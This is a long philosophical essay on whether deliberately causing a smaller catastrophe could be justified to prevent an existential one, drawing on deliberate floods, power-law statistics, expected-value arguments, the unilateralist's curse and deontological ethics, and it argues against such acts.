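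The most recent work studies removing sand instead of deliberately triggering avalanches. In *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model*, de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026) consider a controller who removes sand from squares known to be full, and prove which squares in a fully loaded block are the best targets. In *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model*, de Jongh, Járai and colleagues (2026) ask when repeated removal is worthwhile. In a single row of 99 squares, doing nothing is best if removing a grain is counted as at least as bad as 1,250 topplings. They warn that the model shares only broad features with real avalanches. If it does apply to society, removing a grain is more like dismantling a weapon than setting one off, so it need not hurt anyone.

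### Three deliberate floods

In April 1927 the Mississippi was in record flood, and business leaders in New Orleans persuaded Louisiana's governor to let engineers protect the city by blowing up the levee at Caernarvon, about 13 miles below it. This would flood St. Bernard and Plaquemines parishes, and about 10,000 people there had to leave their homes. The dynamiting began on 29 April. The next day a levee broke upstream, and further breaks drew off so much water that New Orleans would almost certainly have been safe without the dynamiting. In *Rising Tide* (1997), the historian John Barry argues that the city's leaders had reason to expect such breaks and acted largely to reassure banks and investors. The leaders had promised to pay for the damage, but according to Barry, the residents who received money got less than $300 each on average, and many got nothing.

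After that flood, Congress replaced improvised breaches with planned ones. Under a 1928 law, the Army Corps of Engineers laid out the Birds Point–New Madrid floodway, about 130,000 acres of Missouri farmland near Cairo, Illinois, and the government bought the right to flood it. The operating plan specified how high the river had to be before engineers could open the levee. When the river threatened Cairo in spring 2011, Missouri sued to protect the farms. The state lost, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. About 200 people left the floodway, and on 2 May the Corps blew open the levee. The river at Cairo soon began to fall, and there were no reported deaths in the floodway.

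Even this well-planned flood destroyed people's homes and ruined the mostly Black village of Pinhook. In *When They Blew the Levee* (2018), by Todd Lawrence and Elaine Lawless, residents say officials gave them almost no help to get out.

In June 1938, Chinese Nationalist commanders breached the Yellow River's dikes near Huayuankou to stop the Japanese army, which was advancing on the railway junction at Zhengzhou. They kept the plan secret, so most of the people in the water's path had no warning. The river spread across parts of three provinces and did not return to its old course until 1947, after engineers had closed the breach. The Nationalist government later estimated that more than 800,000 people had died. Many historians now put the number at about half a million, and some estimates are much lower. The estimates differ partly because it is hard to separate people who drowned from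 those who died in the hunger and disease that followed.

Historians also disagree about what the flood achieved. It stopped the advance on Zhengzhou and may have given Chinese forces several months to prepare the defense of Wuhan, then the center of the Nationalist war effort. But the Japanese army attacked along the Yangtze River instead and took Wuhan in October. After choosing where to let the water out of the river, the commanders had little control over where it went.

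Foresters and the engineers at Birds Point faced a known hazard whose behavior they could study. They worked within a boundary drawn on a map, followed a plan written before the emergency, and moved people out of danger. They also had legal authority, which opponents could challenge in court. At Caernarvon, the engineers had official permission and the residents had time to leave, but the plan was improvised and the city's leaders misjudged or exaggerated the danger. On the Yellow River, the commanders had authority but few of the other advantages that the foresters and the Birds Point engineers had.

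Foresters also learn by repeating burns. Li and colleagues found that, under similar environmental conditions, California areas with more prescribed burning tended to have fewer escaped fires. Someone who wanted to cause a small catastrophe to protect civilization could not practice in this way.

It isn't clear that a small disaster would reduce the danger of a larger one in the way a small forest fire can. The fire burns brush that could fuel a bigger fire, and a forester can see afterward that the brush is gone. A defender of deliberate catastrophe might argue that a small disaster would similarly remove some of the dangers that civilization builds up, such as large arsenals or fragile supply chains. A limited nuclear war would use up some warheads, but it could also frighten many countries into building more.

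### How damage spreads through a society

Societies can also make a disaster worse after the initial damage is over. Hanson compares this to a fall on a staircase, where the first slip is dangerous mainly because it leads to many more. He argues that the close coordination that makes a modern society productive also makes it easier to disrupt. Factories and hospitals constantly need electricity, water, transport and trained workers, and a long failure in any one of these can stop the others. Because regions specialize, a disaster in one place can cut off supplies to places it did not damage.

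A disaster also changes people's incentives. People keep agreements partly because they expect to deal with each other again, which matters less to someone who may not survive the month. Hanson gives the example of a judge who would normally refuse a bribe but takes one when his life is at stake. Other people then expect thieves to go unpunished, so they stop investing in anything that could be stolen. They may also stop trusting banks or paper money.

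Officials in a crisis have a reason to play down the damage, and the public knows it, so people may ignore even a truthful reassurance. Even if the organizers of a planned disaster knew that the damage would stop at a certain point, they would struggle to convince anyone else. People who did not believe them would hoard food, withdraw their savings or flee, adding to the damage.

As possible evidence for this effect, Hanson compares the physical size of disasters with the harm they do. Very large earthquakes kill more people than their extra energy alone would suggest. He allows that social collapse may not be the reason. For instance, an earthquake under a large city kills more people than an equally strong one in a desert, even if society holds together. He adds that places where people cooperate well can recover quickly from devastating wars, and in his reply to Kaczynski he noted that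 the world economy has not shrunk by half in centuries. Disruptions can therefore spread far beyond their original cause, but they often don't.

### The chance of overshoot

Statisticians can put rough numbers on how often disasters grow very large. For many kinds, the chance that an event's severity S exceeds some level s approximately follows a *power law*:

P(S > s) = c · s^(−α)

The constant c depends on how common the events are, and the exponent α determines how quickly larger ones become rarer. When α is low, the distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that events far larger than the typical one are common enough to cause much of the total harm.

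Suppose that an event is already larger than x. The chance that it also exceeds k times x is

(c · (kx)^(−α)) / (c · x^(−α)) = k^(−α)

The chance of a tenfold overshoot (k = 10) is about 32% if α is 0.5, 10% if α is 1, and 1% if α is 2. The formula does not include the original size x, so wherever the power law holds, starting with a smaller event does not reduce this chance.

Hanson collected published estimates of α for several kinds of disaster. The last two columns of this table apply the formula to them.

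| Kind of disaster | α | Chance of exceeding 10 times a given size | Chance of exceeding 100 times that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles and whooping cough (deaths) | 0.26 | 55% | 30% |
| Wars (deaths) | 0.41 | 39% | 15% |
| Forest fires (area) | 0.66 | 22% | 5% |
| Floods (deaths) | 1.35 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Terrorist attacks (deaths) | 1.4 | 4% | 0.2% |

A heavy tail makes the average outcome much worse than the typical one. Suppose someone starts a disaster that will kill at least one million people, and that α is 0.5. It has an even chance of killing no more than four million. But if the power law holds until deaths reach a world population of eight billion, the average is about 178 million. Half of that average comes from a 1.1% chance that everyone dies. The break-even calculation for a setback used a 1% chance that the disaster would itself become an existential catastrophe. Under these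 assumptions, even a disaster meant to kill a million people would exceed that.

These figures depend on extending the power law far beyond the evidence. No recorded disaster has killed most of humanity, and Hanson acknowledges that researchers dispute how widely power laws apply and whether another curve would fit better. When he extends the pattern of war deaths, his estimate depends heavily on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, he gets a chance of about one in a thousand each year of an event that kills everyone. If people differ greatly, for example because some are remote or well supplied, the chance falls below one in three million.

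Assuming that people differ in this way makes extinction from the planned disaster far less likely, but lowers the average death toll only from 178 million to about 140 million. The danger of an enormous overshoot therefore does not depend on the chance that everyone dies.

### Planned events and unplanned ones

A planner could object that these statistics describe unplanned disasters. When engineers demolish a tower, they don't expect as much damage as when one falls by accident. Prescribed burning supports this objection. Fewer than one prescribed burn in 600 escapes, while about 22% of other forest fires that reach a given size grow to more than ten times that size.

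But foresters achieve this because they can choose the conditions they burn in. Li and colleagues found that wind speed was the main environmental factor in escapes, and a burn crew can wait for a calm day. A large fire can create its own winds, but no opponent directs them. In a war, other people decide what happens next, and they may be trying to do exactly what the planner hoped to prevent.

In June 1914 an assassin in Sarajevo killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne and his wife. Austria-Hungary responded by declaring war on Serbia, and many of its leaders hoped to confine the war there. Within about a week, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were also fighting, and about nine million soldiers eventually died. In statistics on terrorist attacks, the assassination would count as two deaths. The fairly high α for such attacks is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out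 deaths caused by governments' responses.

Contagion is also hard to limit, because each new case can cause others. In 1952 a retired French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, introduced the disease myxomatosis to kill the rabbits on his walled estate. The disease escaped, and within about two years it had killed most of the wild rabbits in France and reached several other countries. He had chosen the place and the target, and he knew that the disease was deadly to rabbits, but he wrongly thought that a wall would contain it. A human disease would be even harder to predict, because people travel, change their behavior when they are afraid, and may hide an infection to avoid quarantine.

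Many wars and outbreaks stay small. By the estimate in the table, about 61% of wars above a given size never reach ten times that size. But Hanson points out that large wars and plagues often begin as small ones, so preventing the small ones may be the best way to prevent the large ones. The lesson from forestry is almost the reverse, because small fires use up the fuel for larger ones. An outbreak can leave its survivors immune, much as a burn leaves less fuel, but a vaccine can often provide immunity with far less risk.

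A planner might try to avoid these dangers by choosing a disaster with firm physical limits, like the flood at Birds Point. But a flood confined to one part of Missouri would not delay dangerous research in other countries. To set technology back worldwide, the damage would have to spread through trade, war or disease, and any of these could make it uncontrollable. A disaster meant as a warning would need to do less damage, because news of it can spread even if the damage doesn't, but a government might still respond to the news by starting a war.

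## Expected value and the errors of those who calculate it

Someone could accept that a deliberate disaster would probably fail and might grow much larger than planned, yet still think it worth attempting. This reasoning usually relies on *expected value*, which people calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If losing all future generations is bad enough, even a tiny chance of preventing that loss can outweigh billions of deaths.

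### What future generations are worth

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the largest difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far larger. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% would also prevent nearly all of humanity's possible history.

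Parfit was comparing outcomes, so his judgment doesn't imply that anyone may start the smaller war to prevent the larger one. His judgment also assumes that the survivors' descendants will have a long and worthwhile history. Some philosophers reject it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), a critique of research on existential risk, cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born.

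Bostrom put numbers on the loss. By an estimate he considered conservative, 10^16 people could still live on Earth. *Philosophy Against the Present*, a critical essay, quotes his conclusion that lowering existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10^−8, so the calculation is

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8

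or a hundred million lives. Cremer and Kemp quote a more extreme version, which allows a 1% chance that 10^54 people will exist. In that case, Bostrom says, a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Multiplying those figures together actually gives a result about a trillion times larger than that, but the conclusion would be the same either way. That is a reason to be wary of the method, because an error of almost any size could go unnoticed.

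Bostrom was arguing that people should give priority to preventing existential catastrophes, but someone could use the same arithmetic to defend causing a smaller catastrophe. Suppose a disaster would certainly kill four billion people. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, causing the disaster has a positive expected value if it lowers the overall chance of extinction by more than one in 2.5 million. If only the eight billion people now alive count, it would have to lower that chance by more than 50 percentage points. With 10^16 lives at stake, the setback that barely passed the break-even condition, by raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to about 80.07%, would appear to save more than 1,700 times as many lives as it took.

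### Bostrom's last resort

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed the "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He presented it as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims besides preventing such disasters. He also argued that countries should be ready to use preemptive force as a last resort.

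Bostrom's example is a laboratory that has built a machine for assembling objects atom by atom. Other laboratories will soon have their own. Designs for self-copying devices that could destroy all life may already be on the internet, and defenses against them are much harder to build. Most countries would hopefully accept limits and monitoring, but some might refuse. Bostrom says the others should first press them to join, then use force or the threat of it if persuasion fails.

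Bostrom set several conditions for such an attack. Failing to act had to be highly likely to lead to an existential catastrophe, and the attackers could use no more force than they needed. They might also owe compensation to people in the attacked country, many of whom would bear little responsibility for what their leaders did. Bostrom wanted the public to consider such cases in advance, because democracies struggle to act before they have seen what is at stake. He thought they could not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because it "might itself be the end".

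The attack Bostrom describes is very different from a deliberate global catastrophe. A state or coalition would act openly, after diplomacy had failed, and would target the dangerous technology. But his requirement of a high probability does not follow from his later arithmetic, because with 10^16 lives at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a devastating attack.

### Häggström's counterexample

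The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström showed where that arithmetic could lead in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He imagined a case in which the president of the United States learns that someone in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world with it. Nobody knows who or where this person is, so the president considers killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to ten billion expected deaths, about 120 times the population of Germany.

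Häggström would not drop the bombs. According to Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review, he still finds expected value useful for explaining the stakes but believes that some acts are forbidden whatever the calculation. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, used the example to attack longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. In *Phil Torres' article*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Häggström confirmed that he generally agrees with longtermism and had meant the example to show how not to apply it.

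One reply to the president's calculation is that it omits side effects. Destroying Germany could start a wider nuclear war, and every other government would have reason to arm itself against the United States. If the attack had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to extinction, it would be a thousand times as dangerous as the person the president wanted to stop. People who focus on the far future can easily neglect such effects. A participant in the forum discussion quotes an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which said that one could often "simply ignore" effects in the first hundred or even thousand years, at least to begin with. On that approach, the initial calculation would leave out the death of everyone in Germany. Greaves and MacAskill later removed the statement.

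In practice this reply is strong, because killing on such a scale always has large side effects. But it makes the wrongness of the attack depend on a forecast. If the president knew that nobody would retaliate or rearm, the reply would no longer apply, and most people would still be horrified by the attack.

Another reply is that tiny probabilities should not dominate decisions. In a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger tells the philosopher Blaise Pascal that he is a wizard and offers him a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But if he decides by multiplying value by probability, he will hand over the wallet whenever the promised reward is large enough. Philosophers call this willingness to pursue very large values at very low odds *fanaticism*.

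Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent solution, but suggest that researchers could set a threshold of plausibility and disregard risks below it. However, risks that are each below the threshold can be likely in combination. If someone ignores a million independent one-in-a-million risks, there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen.

Repeatedly taking gambles with positive expected value can make ruin almost certain. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said that, with some caveats, he would play, and would keep playing. Each round increases the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.12%.

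Defenders of longtermism often answer that the probabilities they care about are not tiny. *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk and suggests that good policies, such as strong arms control, could lower that risk by 1–10%. This is a reasonable defense of spending money on arms control, but it gives someone considering a deliberate disaster no reason to hold back, because the larger the reduction in risk they expect, the more deaths it will seem to justify.

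Häggström replies that expected value is not the whole of morality. The *Response to Torres* post points out that the Germany case is a classic objection to every theory that judges acts only by their results, and that longtermism does not have to rest on such a theory. Greaves and MacAskill also offer an argument for people who reject such theories, but it covers only choices that violate no serious moral constraint, such as where to give money, and so does not apply to bombing Germany.

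If the chance that the weapon will end the world were one in three, the president could no longer dismiss it as tiny. If the attack also had no side effects, anyone who still thought it wrong would have to believe, like Häggström, that expected value is not the whole of morality. They would then need to explain which acts morality forbids and whether saving any number of lives could justify them.

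### The unilateralist's curse

Häggström's president knows the odds, but anyone who considered causing a real disaster would have to estimate them, and many other people might be estimating them too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is dangerous even if all of them want only what is best for everyone. If each can act alone, the person who most overrates the act decides for the whole group.

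Suppose that an act would be harmful, and that 20 people are each able to do it. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, and they make their judgments independently. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. With 100 people it is more than 99%. To keep the chance at 5% for a group of 20, each person would have to make the mistake only about once in 390 times.

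*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the unilateralist's curse with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder often overpays because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The EA Forum's entry on the curse mentions leaks about weapons technology and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. The French doctor whose rabbit disease escaped from his estate also acted on his own judgment.

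The 64% figure assumes that the 20 people judge independently. People who have read the same books and trust the same experts are likely to make the same mistakes. At the extreme, all 20 would be right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody acts would fall back to 5%. But then asking the other 19 for their opinion would not help. A person who worries about shared errors needs to consult people outside the group, who are also the people most likely to object.

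The entry lists three remedies. People can talk to one another before acting, adopt a procedure for deciding as a group, or agree to defer to the others. If the group procedure requires at least three of the 20 to approve the act, the chance of the mistake falls from 64% to about 8%. If it requires a majority, the chance is less than one in a billion.

Deferring makes sense because other people's restraint is evidence that an act is bad. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad. A competent person has a 60% chance of approving it if it is good and a 5% chance if it is bad. Someone who approves of the act should be about 92% confident that it is good. If she then learns that three equally competent people considered it independently and decided against it, her confidence should fall to about 47%. Someone who plans to cause a global catastrophe knows that far more than three people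 have considered the idea, and that almost all of them reject it.

Deferring to others can also block good acts. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many valuable discoveries and reforms began with somebody who ignored a consensus. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall swallowed bacteria to show that they could inflame the stomach, which most specialists doubted. He fell ill, recovered, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

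This objection is strongest against a rule that requires unanimity. Suppose that an act is good and each of 20 people has a 60% chance of recognizing this. If any of them may act alone, somebody almost certainly will. If a majority has to approve, the act has about a 76% chance of going ahead. If everyone has to agree, the chance is about 0.004%, because one mistaken person can stop it.

The objection is also weaker when a mistake would kill other people and could not be undone, as with deliberately causing a catastrophe. If Marshall had been wrong about the bacteria, he would have been the main person to suffer, and other doctors could have repeated or ignored his experiment.

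### Distrust of one's own reasoning

The unilateralist's curse would exist even if everyone were perfectly unselfish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people are. He argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people should distrust their own reasoning when it recommends terrible means.

Yudkowsky bases the argument on human evolution. In a small tribe, a man who seized power could gain food, status and more children. He could sincerely believe that the tribe would be better off with him in charge, and still serve himself once he was. If evolution favored people like this, then someone can feel certain that the common good requires breaking the rules, whether or not it does. Yudkowsky describes humans as running on "corrupted hardware", so people who conclude that they must do something terrible should doubt their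 reasoning before they doubt the rule.

Yudkowsky accepts that consequences matter. He thinks that people who care about them, and know how their own minds fail, would adopt a rule against killing for the greater good and keep to it even when breaking it seemed right. Philosophers can stipulate that killing one person is the only way to save five, but he replies that no human is ever in a position to be so sure. An artificial mind without these flaws might not need the rule.

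Suppose that killing many people really is necessary in one apparent emergency out of 10,000. A careful thinker always recognizes the real case, but also wrongly sees a need to kill in 1% of the others. That produces about 100 false cases for every real one. So when this thinker concludes that mass killing is necessary, there is only about a 1% chance of being right, even though the reasoning fails in only about one case in a hundred.

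Someone committed to expected value could reply that a 1% chance of saving 10^16 lives is still worth acting on. Yudkowsky needs a firm rule partly because a person who treats self-doubt as just another probability can always outweigh it by imagining a larger future. The reply also leaves out the possibility that a mistaken killing would make extinction more likely.

Distrust can also go too far. People can reason their way into doing nothing just as easily as into doing harm, especially if they would lose money or friends by acting. An official who ignores signs of an epidemic may sincerely believe that a warning would cause needless panic. But Yudkowsky's rule concerns terrible means, and someone who refuses to use them can still warn people, raise money or do research.

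The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is an extreme example of what he feared. Its members included doctors and scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that killing could benefit the victims by sparing them further bad karma, so followers who believed him could see murder as kindness. In March 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Members also lived in a closed community, where few people could tell them they were wrong.

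### Secrecy and trust

Anyone planning a deliberate catastrophe would have to keep the plan secret, or the police would stop it. Secrecy makes errors much harder to find. Shovelain and Turchin published their draft, so any reader can find the mistakes that make its forecast of the danger far too high. A secret group relying on a similar calculation might never learn of the errors in it.

Agreement within a secret group is also poor evidence that its plan is sound. Conspirators have to choose recruits who seem likely to agree, and members who develop doubts may leave or keep quiet. After a few years, everyone who remains may support the plan. A member may then think that many intelligent people have checked the reasoning and approved it, when the group has only selected people who were likely to approve.

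A single act of this kind would damage trust in everyone who works on catastrophic risk. Much of their work depends on laboratories reporting accidents, companies letting outsiders test their systems, and governments listening to warnings. After an attack by someone who shared these researchers' concerns and vocabulary, a laboratory director might reasonably refuse to let any of them in. Even announcing an intention to act can do harm, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues about plans for a pivotal act.

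The collapse of FTX in November 2022 gives some idea of the damage, though the reaction to a deliberate mass killing would be far worse. Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and supports much of the research on existential risk. A year later a jury convicted him of fraud. Charities lost grants he had promised, and critics blamed the movement's way of thinking for his conduct, although its leaders condemned the fraud.

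Members of the movement had already raised a related danger in the 2021 discussion of Torres's article. One contributor warned that some statements of longtermism left a small risk that somebody would use them to justify atrocities, because the probabilities are so subjective. Another answered that helping future people rarely conflicts with helping people alive today, since preventing pandemics and nuclear war does both. A third objected that if the theory implies such conflicts but nobody meets them, either people are not really following the theory or they have failed to notice the conflicts.

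### Response risk

Governments can also do great harm while trying to prevent a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call this *response risk*, a term they take from risk assessment in other fields. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, considers the dangers of responses to climate change along with those of climate change. Deliberately causing a catastrophe would be an extreme example, because the response would itself be a disaster.

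Most of Cremer and Kemp's examples involve governments. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it became part of the basis for mass surveillance in the United States. Fear of a surprise nuclear attack led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and governments may invoke more powers when they expect more deaths. But the study gives little support to the idea that a crisis is safer when leaders face fewer limits.

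Cremer and Kemp think the approach Bostrom founded is especially likely to produce dangerous responses, because almost any measure can seem small beside the loss of an enormous future. They point to his 2002 discussion of preemptive force, and to his later suggestion that constant worldwide surveillance might be necessary if a technology let individuals destroy civilization. They worry that other people could use the same ideas to justify terrible things, though they don't accuse most researchers of wanting to do such things themselves.

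The researchers they criticize have some good answers. Bostrom treated force as a last resort, and he acknowledged in the paper on surveillance that building such a system risks totalitarian rule. He and two other philosophers described the unilateralist's curse. The *Response to Torres* post answers similar criticisms, and several of its points apply here. It rejects mass surveillance on the ground that the worst dangers come from states and large companies, so watching everyone else would reduce the risk very little. It also says that longtermists prioritize peace and disarmament.

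These answers show that people can take existential risk seriously without supporting extreme measures. But the answers don't fully address the concern about misuse, because a leader who wants an excuse can cite how large the future could be and leave out the conditions.

Cremer and Kemp propose a democratic remedy, in which assemblies of ordinary citizens would deliberate on proposals for reducing risk and a wider public would approve them. They consider it "vanishingly unlikely" that a diverse group would sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. They also expect voters to reject plans that could kill a sizable share of the electorate.

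That protection is weaker when the victims live somewhere else. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war, and a majority said they would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Germans would have no vote on whether an American president should destroy their country. If everyone who might die had to be consulted, a plan for a worldwide catastrophe would need the approval of people in every country, and no existing institution could ask them.

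## Whether some may be harmed to save others

Deliberately causing a small disaster might be wrong even if someone could show that it would prevent the larger catastrophe, that it would stay small, and that nothing milder would work.

In *Watchmen* (1986–87), a comic by Alan Moore and Dave Gibbons, the United States and the Soviet Union are close to nuclear war in an alternative 1985. Adrian Veidt (Ozymandias), a businessman and former crime-fighter, secretly hires artists and scientists to create a monster. He teleports it into New York, where it dies on arrival and kills half the people in the city. The world believes aliens have attacked, and the two governments stop fighting each other. Because Veidt gets the result he planned, anyone who thinks he acted wrongly needs a reason other than the chance of failure.

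### The case for Veidt

*Consequentialists* judge an act only by its results. New York had about seven million people in 1985, and Veidt kills about half of them, or 3.5 million. If the war would have killed a billion people, he prevents nearly 300 deaths for each one he causes.

A defender can also argue from the victims' point of view. Suppose the war would have killed 90% of New Yorkers. Before anyone knows who will die, each New Yorker has a 10% chance of surviving the war and a 50% chance of surviving the monster, so Veidt's plan makes each of them safer. Of the people he kills, about 3.15 million would have died in the war within days or weeks anyway, and about 350,000 lose the rest of their lives. Someone who rejects the plan out of concern for New Yorkers seems to be choosing something worse for them.

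This argument is powerful, but it works only if the war is both close and nearly certain. If the risk is one in six, as Ord estimates for this century, a disaster that killed half of humanity would raise a typical person's risk of dying in a catastrophe from about 17% at most to at least 50%. A woman of 70 is also unlikely to live to see a catastrophe fifty years away, so a disaster today could kill her without protecting her from anything. For less certain or more distant dangers, a defender has to appeal to future generations rather than claim that the victims would choose the disaster for their own sake.

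Consequentialism has a well-known difficulty even when it is clear how many people would die either way. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. If the killing has no other effects, a consequentialist has to approve of it, which appalls almost everyone else. Some consequentialists reply that people should follow whichever rules have the best results overall, including a rule against killing patients. That reply makes sense in a hospital, but Veidt gets a better result by breaking the rule against killing, and a consequentialist who would still follow the rule in his position has to explain why.

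### Starting a new danger

*Deontologists* hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. They often test their principles on the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and someone can turn it onto a siding where it will kill one. Most people think it is permissible to turn the trolley, but wrong for a surgeon to kill one person and use the organs to save five patients.

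One explanation relies on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. On this view, a man who holds a baby's head under water breaks a different and stricter duty than one who walks past a baby lying face down in a puddle, though walking past is also terrible. Many deontologists also treat redirecting an existing danger, as in turning the trolley, as less serious than creating one. They would not let anyone set a trolley rolling toward one person to save five.

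The engineers who opened the levee at Birds Point redirected a flood that was already coming. But someone who starts a war or an epidemic to prevent a later catastrophe creates a new danger, as Veidt does in *Watchmen*.

Critics find this distinction too weak to justify letting so many people die. It can also look self-absorbed to protect one's own innocence while billions die. A deontologist can answer that the rule exists to protect New Yorkers, not Veidt's conscience. But the people whom the war would kill have rights too, and if violating rights is so bad, it seems odd to forbid one violation that would prevent many more. The usual reply is that each person has a duty not to violate rights, which differs from a duty to minimize everyone's violations. That reply is consistent, but it becomes harder to accept as more people are at risk.

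### People who would die anyway

Some deontologists make an exception for bringing forward a death that is about to happen. In the encyclopedia's example, a man is falling to his death and dragging his rescuer with him, and the rescuer may cut the rope. By the same reasoning, people in a lifeboat might also be allowed to kill one of the group if all of them would otherwise die.

An English court considered a real case of this kind in 1884. After their yacht sank, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens drifted for almost three weeks before killing Richard Parker, the 17-year-old cabin boy, who was already very ill. They and a third man ate him, and a ship rescued the three men four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have starved if they had not eaten him, and that Parker would probably have died first. The judges still ruled that necessity was no defense to murder. Lord Coleridge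 asked in the judgment who was to decide when such a killing was necessary, since the person deciding might benefit from it. The government then reduced the death sentences to six months in prison.

Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to protect people on the ground. The judges held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they have only minutes to live.

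Even people who find both rulings too strict would struggle to extend the exception to a distant catastrophe. The falling man has seconds left and is pulling his rescuer down with him. If extinction is decades away and far from certain, nobody can say that the victims of a smaller catastrophe today were about to die anyway, and most of them endanger no one.

### Means and side effects

Another explanation of the trolley cases is the *doctrine of double effect*, which comes from Catholic theology. It forbids intending serious harm to an innocent person, either as a goal or as a means to something better. It can allow an act that causes the same harm as a side effect, if the good is great enough. The surgeon would harm the patient as a means, because saving the others requires the patient's organs. Turning the trolley would save the others even if the worker on the siding jumped clear, so his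 death is an unintended side effect.

One test of whether a plan uses its victims as a means is whether it would still work if everyone escaped. A catastrophe meant as a warning usually would not, because the deaths are what frighten governments. In *Watchmen*, if Veidt had given New Yorkers time to leave, the monster would have appeared in an empty city and the world might have treated it as a curiosity. He uses the people he kills much as a surgeon uses a patient he kills for organs to save others.

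In some versions of the setback argument, the deaths would be a foreseen side effect. Someone who wanted to destroy dangerous laboratories and the industries that supply them could sincerely hope that everybody got out. But the setback that Wells expected would make humanity safer partly by leaving fewer people to cause danger. Anyone who caused it for that reason would need people to die, because a collapse that everyone survived would not reduce the population.

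The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out how easily a planner can get around the doctrine. A bomber who wants to terrify an enemy into surrender could say he only needs the civilians to *seem* dead until the war is over. Veidt could say the same about New York. Most people would think he intends the deaths, but it is hard to state a rule that shows why.

Some rights-based theories appeal to a right not to be used instead of to the planner's intentions. They forbid any plan that relies on a person's body, work or talents without that person's consent. This rules out Veidt's plan, because it relies on his victims' bodies. These theories may still permit a setback that kills people only as a side effect, even though it is the larger disaster, provided that the good results are large enough.

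Few people would accept that conclusion, because a side effect on this scale matters in itself. Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that political leaders already face an extreme moral choice when they know that an act will kill innocent people, even if they do not intend the deaths. If a planner expected four billion deaths, those deaths would remain a major consideration even if the planner regretted them.

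### How much harm could override a right

Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. Many deontologists cannot accept this if the world really would perish. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, is the best-known defender of *threshold deontology*, the view that rights may not be violated for a greater good unless the harm averted passes a very high threshold. In the encyclopedia's example, it might be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do it to save a thousand.

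Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objects that nobody can explain why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. A fixed threshold also has a strange consequence. Suppose killing an innocent person becomes permissible when it would save a thousand people, and only 999 are in danger. Someone could then make the killing permissible by pushing one more person into danger, since the killing would save that person too. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Michael Moore describes Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". Moore thinks whether Alexander is right depends on a more basic question about deontology.

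The lack of an exact number probably does not, by itself, rule out a threshold. Nobody can say which hair a man has to lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald. Likewise, saving two lives might clearly fall short of the threshold and saving a billion might clearly pass it. The example of the 999 is harder to answer because it shows that a person could manipulate the threshold.

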